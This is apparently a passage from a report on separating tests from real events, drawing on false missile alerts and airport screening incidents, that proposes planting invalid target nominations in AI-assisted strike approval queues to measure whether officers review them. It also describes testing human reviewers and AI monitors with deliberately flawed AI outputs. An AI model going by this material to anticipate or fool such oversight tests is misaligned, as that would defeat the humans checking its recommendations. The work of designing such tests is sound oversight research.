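If a military planted invalid nominations to measure reflexive approval, someone could act on a test as though it were real, or dismiss a real event as a test. Air defence crews, emergency agencies and airports have faced both dangers for decades because they run tests on the equipment they use for real warnings.

Four barriers can keep a test from causing harm. The organisation can keep test data out of live systems, or label it so that everyone except the person taking the test recognises it as test data. It can end the test with a message once that person has responded, as in TIP. It can also tell staff that an exercise is running.

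### The missile warning of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The displays were showing a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. The system automatically sent the warning on to other command centres, including the Pentagon's.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Carter, forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they followed the procedures for a real attack. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also received data directly from the warning sensors, and within a minute they noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles,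 but the radars detected none and the early-warning satellites showed no launches. An emergency conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

Even so, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that nobody ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to the headline of another National Security Archive publication, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown wanted to reassure the president, so his account may be too favourable.

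The separation of test and live data failed while NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the regular warning display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

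Brown reported that staff were banned from connecting the test computer to the main system unless they coordinated in advance and warned everyone concerned. NORAD later built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Its computers worked like those at headquarters, so staff no longer had to test software on the live system.

The false attack was fairly easy to disprove because the test data did not match what the sensors showed. A more realistic test, with matching satellite and radar data, would have been much more dangerous. Planted strike nominations also become more dangerous as they become more realistic. In a realistic test, the planted error should run through the whole file, which leaves no contradiction to alert someone who receives the file after the officer has approved it.

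### Test messages that looked like attack warnings

Seven months later, NORAD sent out false warnings on 3 and 6 June 1980. GAO traced them to messages that NORAD regularly sent to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component replaced some of the zeros with other digits, so the test messages looked like reports of a mass attack.

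In the first incident, the messages reported two missiles and then 200, according to the National Security Archive. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Commanders called off further action because the warning sensors again showed nothing unusual.

The test's design made the component's fault dangerous. Nothing in the message identified it as a line check, so a few wrong digits made it look real. NORAD switched to standard communications test messages, which did not resemble attack warnings, and added software to check that outgoing messages matched the original data.

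During one of these alarms, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly received a call at three in the morning saying that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and learned that the alarm was false just before he was going to call Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

### The Hawaii missile alert

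Hawaii's emergency management agency was running a drill on 13 January 2018 when, at 8:07 a.m., phones and broadcasters across the state carried a false warning that a ballistic missile was approaching. The warning told people to take shelter immediately and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

The drill took place as the night shift handed over to the day shift. It ran without enough supervision because the two supervisors misunderstood each other, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC, the US communications regulator, investigated the alert. Maui Now reported that the drill message included the word "exercise" three times, but also the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert heard that phrase but not "exercise", and believed the threat was real.

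This explanation comes from a written statement that the officer's agency passed to the FCC. The investigators could not fully assess it because they had not been able to interview the officer. But the contradictory wording was a problem regardless of what this officer heard. According to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018), the FCC recommended that emergency workers stop using "this is not a drill" in drills.

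The software did little to prevent the mistake. Staff sent test and live alerts from the same interface, choosing a prepared message from a drop-down menu, according to a news report posted on RallyPoint. After the incident, the agency suspended its drills and decided to require a second person to confirm each alert.

According to Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert*, the agency announced on social media after 13 minutes that the alert was false. A correction through the official alert system took 38 minutes. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), an FCC official's testimony to the Senate, describes widespread panic made worse by the delay.

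In Hawaii, the drill had a contradictory label, the officer apparently did not know it was a drill, and the software did not adequately separate practice alerts from real ones. A second person might have caught the error, but only if they knew about the drill, because two officers who had both heard "this is not a drill" could have agreed to send the alert.

### Projected bombs and stored grenades

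Threat image projection depends heavily on the message that tells screeners an image was a test. On 19 April 2006, a screener at Hartsfield-Jackson airport in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb on the X-ray monitor. She pressed the button that should have shown whether the image was a test, but it did not respond, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*.

The technology magazine Baseline reported that a screener and her supervisor checked every bag on the belt and found nothing resembling the image on her screen. Security checkpoints closed for about two hours, which disrupted at least 120 flights. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $1.3 million. The TSA said that the image was a projection and that a software malfunction had prevented the words "This is a test" from appearing. Its director said he was pleased with how the screeners had performed.

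The screeners had good reason to continue after the search, because finding nothing did not prove that the image was a test. The bag could already have left the checkpoint, as had happened at Chicago's Midway airport on 15 November 2004. A hand grenade appeared on a monitor there, and the passenger left with the bag before anyone could search it, so the authorities evacuated the terminal, according to Security Info Watch's *Screener Errors Triggered False Alarms, Evacuating Chicago's Midway Airport* (2004).

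The Midway image was also false, but it came from an archive of real weapons that screeners had found earlier and managers kept for training, not from a projection. Someone had left the image open at a shift change, so pressing the TIP button did not make it disappear. Stored images of guns had caused similar alarms at Dulles and Miami airports a few days before. In all three cases, the separation between training material and live screening failed.

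The TSA first blamed software for the 2004 alarms and later concluded that staff had made mistakes. The missing message in Atlanta is well documented, but a software fault is only the TSA's initial explanation, given when it did not yet know why the message had failed to appear.

A similar incident may have shut down Vancouver's airport in September 2006. Canada's screening authority first called it an alleged security breach. It later told CTV News that the X-ray image of an explosive was a training image activated by mistake, according to a report reposted in *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More* (Strazzere, 2006).

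A TSA spokeswoman said in Security Info Watch's *Airport Terminal Evacuated in Virginia* (2004) that screeners at Dulles had been unsure whether the monitor showed a test image or a bag containing a gun. The authorities evacuated the terminal to be safe. If the gun had been real and the screeners had guessed that it was a test, they could have let an armed passenger through.

### A real hijacking during an exercise

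On 11 September 2001, staff at the US Northeast Air Defense Sector, part of NORAD, were unsure whether a reported hijacking was real or part of an exercise. The sector was in the middle of Vigilant Guardian, an exercise with separate events over several days. At 8:37:52 a.m., air traffic controllers in Boston called to report that a hijacked aircraft was heading for New York and to ask for fighters.

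In a recording played at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), the response to the call was "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller answered that it was neither an exercise nor a test, and the sector promptly ordered two fighters in Massachusetts to battle stations.

The doubt lasted only seconds and almost certainly did not affect the outcome. American Airlines Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center at 8:46:40, less than nine minutes after the call. During those minutes, the sector's commander sought authorisation to launch the fighters, and staff had trouble finding the aircraft on radar because the hijackers had turned off its transponder, which broadcasts identity and altitude. The fighters took off at about 8:53 without a target.

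Miles Kara, who worked on the Commission's investigation, later reviewed the sector's tapes in *9-11*, on the website oredigger61. No exercise activity was under way on the operations floor when Boston called. At about 9:30, however, simulated radar data began appearing on the staff's screens, apparently because nobody had turned off the exercise feed. The officer in charge noticed almost immediately and ordered staff to switch it off, which they did in less than ten seconds.

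At about 8:44, one officer remarked that he had never seen so many real events during an exercise. More than an hour later, someone asked whether it was all an exercise, then laughed. The Commission's staff nevertheless concluded that exercises had not interfered with NORAD's response, according to oredigger61.

Knowing about an exercise normally helps people avoid mistaking a test for an attack. On 11 September, it briefly made people unsure whether a real attack was part of an exercise, until they asked the caller, who knew it was real. An officer who knows that some nominations are planted could have the same doubt about any suspicious file, but answering the officer truthfully would spoil the test if the file was planted.

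### Which barriers failed

The table lists the barrier that failed in each incident and what resolved the confusion.

| Incident | Barrier that failed | What resolved the confusion |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Separation of test and live data | Satellites and radars showed no attack; under six minutes, by Brown's account |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Labelling of test messages | Sensors showed no attack |
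| Dulles, Miami and Midway, 2004 | Separation of training images from live screening | Searches and an investigation; about an hour to reopen the terminal at Dulles |
| Atlanta, 2006 | Message that ends a test | Staff traced the image to TIP; about two hours |
| Air defence sector, 2001: Boston's call | Knowledge of whether the exercise was running | The caller's answer; seconds |
| Air defence sector, 2001: simulated radar | Separation of exercise and live data | Staff turned off the feed; under ten seconds after the order |
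| Hawaii, 2018 | Labelling, knowledge of the drill, and separation of test and live alerts | Public corrections; 13 minutes on social media, 38 through the alert system |

People resolved the confusion fastest when they had a reliable source outside the test, such as a radar or a caller who knew what was happening. Most people in Hawaii had no independent way to check the warning, so they had to wait for a correction. A strike team might not have a second source either, and it could finish an attack in less time than the correction in Hawaii took.

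These incidents show that tests and real events can be confused, but not how often this happens. GAO lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when NORAD's warnings led to a threat assessment conference. Three of the five involved test data or line-check messages, but GAO did not report how many tests NORAD ran without trouble, so these figures don't show how often tests caused alarms. The airport incidents have the same limitation, because screeners see large numbers of projections and the news doesn't cover tests that end normally.

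Mistaking a test for a real event is also more likely to leave a public record than mistaking a real event for a test. An airport evacuation attracts attention even if there was no bomb, but a real warning that someone dismisses as a test may go unnoticed unless it leads to a disaster. In an approval queue, an officer might correctly reject an invalid nomination but assume it was planted, and so not report the database error behind it. The log would show a correct decision, and the same building could be nominated again.

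## Placing known invalid targets in a weapon approval queue

No military appears to have published a trial of planting invalid target nominations among real ones, or doctrine that calls for one, though a classified programme may exist. The closest published proposals concern other kinds of approval. Several professions already run such tests during ordinary work.

### Proposals and precedents

The reliance drills proposed by Hunter and colleagues come closest to placing known invalid targets in a weapon approval queue, but their military version would run only in a training environment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to measure how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. It notes that outside testers have planted failures to test two companies' automated monitors, but that nobody has published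 a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations add known bad outputs or replays of near misses to the items that people approve, then measure how many the reviewers catch.

Military proposals have concentrated on testing the software. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) calls for teams that look for a model's weaknesses and can block its deployment, but this would not test the officer. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that a military should test the whole arrangement, including the software, data, officers, command structure and pace of work.

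US policy allows such a test but does not require one. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets. DiNapoli (2026) objects in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for the quality of a person's involvement. A military could base such a standard on an officer's record of rejecting planted nominations.

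A crime laboratory may be the best working model. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes mock cases into the work of six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Its quality staff first studied how real evidence reached each section so that mock cases would arrive the same way. US clinical laboratories also have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. A military would have to stop an approved mock strike before anyone carried it out, whereas a laboratory can discard a mock result.

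### Writing a seeded target

A small test cell outside the officers' chain of command should write the planted nominations, or seeds. The cell would need an intelligence analyst, a military lawyer and someone who has worked in the queue. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would be a natural place for it, but Shoker and Dorsey report that the center's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025.

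The cell should take a real nomination it has confirmed to be valid and change one thing to make it invalid. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends this method for testing the judgement of AI systems in science. If an officer approves the altered file, the cell knows which problem the officer missed. The cell has to carry the change through every page that a real error would affect, but the file must still contain something that exposes it.

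*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) follows the same rule in a test of AI overseers. Each wrong recommendation breaks exactly one requirement, and the evidence of the violation is always visible, so missing information can't explain a failure to notice it. The table lists four flaws that a cell could use.

| Flaw | What the file claims | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected site | A building is a barracks | A recent image shows an ambulance bay and a public entrance |
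| Stale imagery | An image shows the site as it is now | The image's date, and a later report of construction there |
| Friendly unit | The area is clear of friendly troops | That morning's position report puts a patrol inside it |
| Misread behaviour | Men are loading explosives into a car | Video shows water jugs, and children getting in |

Minab is a precedent for stale information. US Central Command reportedly based its coordinates there on outdated intelligence, according to Air Force Times. The water jug example comes from Just Security, which describes two strikes on civilian cars that observers had seen people loading. Nobody outside the military knows whether software nominated either car.

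Before using a seed, the cell should have several experienced officers review it with plenty of time and no software recommendation. If they don't all reject it, the seed is too ambiguous to count against anyone. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar check for past cases. Reviewers with enough time and resources establish the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with what people decide under their normal workload.

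Software should handle flaws that a simple rule can catch. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted defects, such as an outdated snapshot, in 24 dossiers of technical evidence. Two AI verifiers accepted all 24, while a checker with a fixed rule for each kind of defect rejected all 24. The checker's task was easy because the people who wrote it knew which defects to look for. Still, if a military doesn't allow images more than 30 days old, software should block those files so that the officer can focus on questions that need judgement.

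### Keeping an approved seed away from a weapon

Requiring proof that a nomination is real would be safer than keeping a list of seeds to block, because one missing entry would let a planted strike through. Real nominations would receive a release code when they enter the queue, and seeds would never have one. After an officer approves a file, a separate program, the gate, would pass the approval to the strike planners only if the code is valid. If a real nomination lost its code, the gate would hold up that strike, but no false strike would be released.

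The gate needs backups. The officer's screen can show coordinates that are left out of the record the planning software reads, so that a seed that gets past the gate has no coordinates to target. Everyone who might handle the file after the officer should be able to see that it is a test, which NORAD's staff could not do in the 1979 false alarm.

Afterwards, the cell also has to delete the false entries it created. Otherwise, a false entry about a clinic could stay in an intelligence database or be used to train the nominating software.

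Even a good gate would have many chances to fail. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, so a campaign of that size could involve 10,000 real nominations in a month. With three seeds for every 100 real nominations, the military would plant 300 that month. If officers rejected 80% of them, the gate would have to stop the other 60. A gate that failed once in 1,000 times would have about a 6% chance of letting at least one through, and only the additional barriers would then prevent an attack.

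When an officer approves a seed, the system should identify it as a seed as soon as the gate confirms that it has stopped the file. When an officer rejects a seed, the officer should record a reason before the system identifies it, and the cell should compare that reason with the planted flaw. If the two differ, the officer may have found a real error in the nomination that the cell copied, and someone has to investigate it.

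The commander on duty should also be able to suspend seeding immediately. Hunter and colleagues suggest a similar power for doctors facing an emergency.

### What follows a failure

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list three conditions for noticing an AI system's mistakes: the reviewer must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. The cell has made sure that the file contains the information, so an officer who fails the test most likely either missed it or misinterpreted it. An officer who never opened the recent image needs a different response from one who studied it and mistook the ambulance bay for a loading dock.

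One failure justifies a short private conversation with the file open. After two in a row, a colleague should re-examine the officer's recent approvals, starting with strikes that have not yet taken place. After five, the officer should stop approving strikes until someone has found the cause. If most officers approve the same seed, the cause is more likely to be the layout of the file or the workload than individual carelessness.

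### Three places to run the test

| | Simulator | Parallel queue of past cases | Live queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Invented or altered files | Archived nominations whose validity the military has settled, plus seeds | Current nominations, plus seeds |
| Connection to weapons | None | None | Through the gate |
| What officers know | This is a test | This is a test, unless the military conceals which shifts use old cases | Some files are tests, but not which |
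| Main use | Teaching, and trying out new seeds | Measuring wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections | Measuring ordinary behaviour |

Testing officers in a simulator is safe, but it can overstate how well they perform on duty. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which may inflate their accuracy. An officer who fails in a simulator probably can't find the flaw, but one who passes can find it when looking for it and may still not look on an ordinary night.

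An advantage of the parallel queue is that the military also knows which nominations were valid. Suppose one officer rejects 80% of invalid nominations and 5% of valid ones, while another rejects 90% and 25%. The second officer catches more invalid nominations but is worse at telling them from valid ones, with a d′ of about 2.0 against the first officer's 2.5. A score based only on seeds would wrongly rank the second officer higher.

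Past cases alone would not supply enough invalid nominations. If 1% were invalid, the military would need 20,000 archived files to get 200 invalid ones, and someone would have had to identify each error. So the cell would still have to write seeds. Officers might also recognise old cases, so the files should come from another unit or region.

Seeding the live queue is the only way to see what officers do when they believe a strike may follow, and the only way seeds can directly raise the share of invalid nominations in their real work. It is also the only form of the test that could itself kill someone, and Hunter and colleagues' reasoning would rule it out. A military that disagreed should at least limit seeding to strikes planned hours ahead, after running the same gate in a simulator long enough to learn how often it fails.

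### How many seeds it takes

Let p be the invalid share of real nominations and q the share that the military wants officers to encounter. With s seeds for every real nomination, the invalid share of the whole queue is (p + s) / (1 + s). Setting this equal to q gives

s = (q − p) / (1 − q)

Raising the share of invalid nominations in the queue from 1% to 4% takes 0.03 / 0.96, or about three planted invalid targets per 100 real nominations. The military has to estimate p, the share of real nominations that are invalid, because it doesn't know about the invalid ones that everyone missed.

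The table applies this to 1,000 real nominations, 10 of which are invalid. It uses the idealised observer from the theory of the low-prevalence effect, who has a d′ of 2.5, treats both errors as equally bad and adjusts fully to the share of invalid files.

| Invalid share of the queue | Seeds per 100 real nominations | Real invalid nominations caught, of 10 | Valid nominations rejected, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
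| 1% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 25% | 32 | 8 | 45 |
| 50% | 98 | 9 | 105 |

Officers would probably adjust less than this, and three seeds per 100 may be too few to change their behaviour at all.

Finding a reflexive approver takes far fewer seeds. Suppose careful officers reject 80% of seeds and reflexive ones reject 5%. The probability of approving five seeds in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100, for a careful officer and 0.95⁵, or 77%, for a reflexive one. Five straight approvals are about 2,400 times more likely from the reflexive officer. If seeds make up 3% of the queue, an officer will see five in about 170 nominations. By then a reflexive officer would probably have approved one or two real invalid nominations as well. That is a reason to act after two straight approvals, which are already about 23 times more likely from a reflexive officer.

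The ratio depends on how difficult the seeds are. If careful officers reject only 40% of a hard set, the reflexive officer is just 10 times as likely as a careful one to approve five in a row. Such a run also becomes more likely by chance as the record grows. Over 200 seeds, a careful officer has about a 5% chance of approving five in a row at some point, so a supervisor should judge the whole record, not just its worst stretch.

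Ranking competent officers is much harder. A military would need about 200 seeds per officer to have an 80% chance of telling one who rejects 80% of seeds from one who rejects 90%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each officer would have to review some 6,600 nominations to see that many seeds, which would take almost two years at ten a day. Airport records also show that scores based on a few dozen tests are unreliable.

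A military can measure a whole unit sooner. Twenty officers who each reviewed about 330 nominations would together see 200 seeds. That is enough to estimate the unit's average to within roughly six percentage points if the officers are similar.

### Which feedback to give

Training could make the low-prevalence effect worse. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study in which volunteers judged images of skin lesions. After a block in which disease was rare and they got feedback, volunteers were less willing to report disease in the next block. A course that copied the real 1% share of invalid nominations and gave feedback on every answer could therefore make officers less willing to reject nominations once they started work.

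Training with many invalid files should have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people in the burst experiments used the bursts to estimate how common targets were overall, because they got feedback only during the bursts. An officer could review 40 simulated files before a shift, half of them invalid, with feedback after each. This would put no simulated files in the live queue. But the benefit fades quickly, and repeating the exercise after every 100 nominations would add 40% to the number of files the officer reviews.

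In a live queue, the system should tell officers when they approve a planted invalid target, but it should not confirm each ordinary approval, because constant confirmation can strengthen the bias toward approving.

Telling the officer immediately that a file was a seed is more likely to change what they do next, but it also shows them what a seed looks like. An immediate message is still worthwhile when the officer has approved a seed, because they may be treating real files the same way. News of a correct rejection can wait until the end of the shift.

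The message should show the page that exposed the error. Officers may otherwise be hard to convince, because they can feel certain about a wrong approval. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, participants made more errors with comparatively high confidence when fakes were rare.

### Objections and replies

Officers who become readier to reject will also reject some valid targets. Modern War Institute makes the general point that no system, human or machine, can eliminate both missed threats and wrongful identifications. In the table, going from 1% to 4% adds about two correct rejections and five wrongful ones per 1,000 real nominations. A rejection need not be final, though. A second officer could easily re-examine all 11 rejected files. The delay would matter most for targets that move, such as missile launchers.

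Units should not use seeds in urgent defence. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a test during that minute could have led to deaths if the threat had been real. For planned strikes, the delay is small. An officer who reviews 400 nominations in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, so 12 seeds would take about 14 minutes. The unit should add that time to the shift, or the officer will have less time for real nominations.

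Officers may learn to recognise seeds by details such as an unusual author code or a missing edit history. The cell can check by showing officers a mixture of seeds and real nominations and asking which are which. About 200 answers would usually reveal whether they can answer correctly 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected from guessing. The cell can also plant altered files that remain valid, so that signs of editing don't reveal that a target is invalid. The gate would have to stop these altered files too.

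A more dangerous habit would be to treat every invalid nomination as "only a test". Officers who did this would usually be right, because if 1% of real nominations are invalid and seeds raise the invalid share of the queue to 4%, about three-quarters of the invalid nominations are seeds. Every rejection should therefore follow the same procedure, in which the officer records the reason and only the test cell decides whether the rejection needs further investigation.

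Deception is easier to defend if officers know about the programme. The military can tell them that some nominations are tests, explain what happens if they fail one, and ask for their agreement before they join the unit. The radiologists in the mammography study had agreed to a similar test and still missed many cancers.

Operators could be distressed to learn that they approved a strike on a clinic, even though the clinic was never in danger. Hunter and colleagues recommend using debriefings to tell military operators about mental health support and to explain that they should neither trust AI advice blindly nor reject all of it.

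Managers also have reasons to distort the results. A commander who wants a good score can ask for easy seeds, and one who wants more strikes can reward fast approvals. Gaube and colleagues warn that such productivity targets can undermine oversight. An independent cell should choose the seeds and periodically repeat a secret standard set so that results can be compared across months. It should also report how many valid files officers reject. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

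The legal objection is that a military must take constant care to spare civilians, and should not put false information into the system it uses to choose targets. Villar explains in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and argues that a person's authorisation does not meet this duty if that person lacks the context to judge the target.

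A poorly isolated test could violate the duty, but a safe one could help a military meet it by showing whether its officers really verify targets. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology which makes extra precautions feasible can raise the legal standard. A test might also raise it. A commander who learned that officers approve half of all planted targets could hardly keep relying on their approval alone, so some militaries may prefer not to run the test.

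### Cheaper checks

The approval log already contains some evidence of whether an officer is reviewing nominations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers human review of AI-built software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Suppose 1% of nominations are invalid and an officer has rejected none of the last 500. An officer who catches 80% of invalid nominations would have at most a 2% chance of such a record, while one who approves reflexively and catches only 5% would have up to a 78% chance. The second officer is about 43 times as likely to produce this record. This is weaker evidence than an officer approving five planted invalid targets, and it depends on knowing the real error rate. But checking the log takes almost no effort and endangers nobody.

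Decision times are just as easy to collect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the time officers have with the time a competent reviewer needs. If a proper review takes five minutes and the queue allows 72 seconds, the military can tell without seeds that it needs more officers or fewer nominations. Long decision times are less informative, since an officer can leave a file open while doing something else. A short time may also mean that commanders asked for only a brief check, as the accounts of Lavender suggest.

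Audits examine real approvals, so they can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. They are slow to measure a miss rate because most approvals are correct. If 1% of nominations are invalid, an audit of 500 approvals would find, on average, about one mistake if the officer catches 80% of invalid nominations and about five if the officer catches 5%. Auditors can learn more from each file if officers must record why they approved it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements.

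An independent second review can stop a real invalid strike, which a seed cannot do directly. Reviewing every file twice doubles the work, though, and the second officer may miss the same errors as the first. The second officer should at least decide before seeing the first officer's answer or the software's recommendation. A military could require a second review for all strikes near homes, schools and hospitals, and for a random sample of the rest. Seeds would still be useful for testing whether the second officer was paying attention.

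None of these checks shows what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that machine-made target lists can narrow the choice so much that reviewers never see other targets or options other than a strike. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people, mainly to preserve their skills. In targeting, analysts could assess a sample of cases using the original intelligence, without the software's list, and then compare their conclusions with its nominations.
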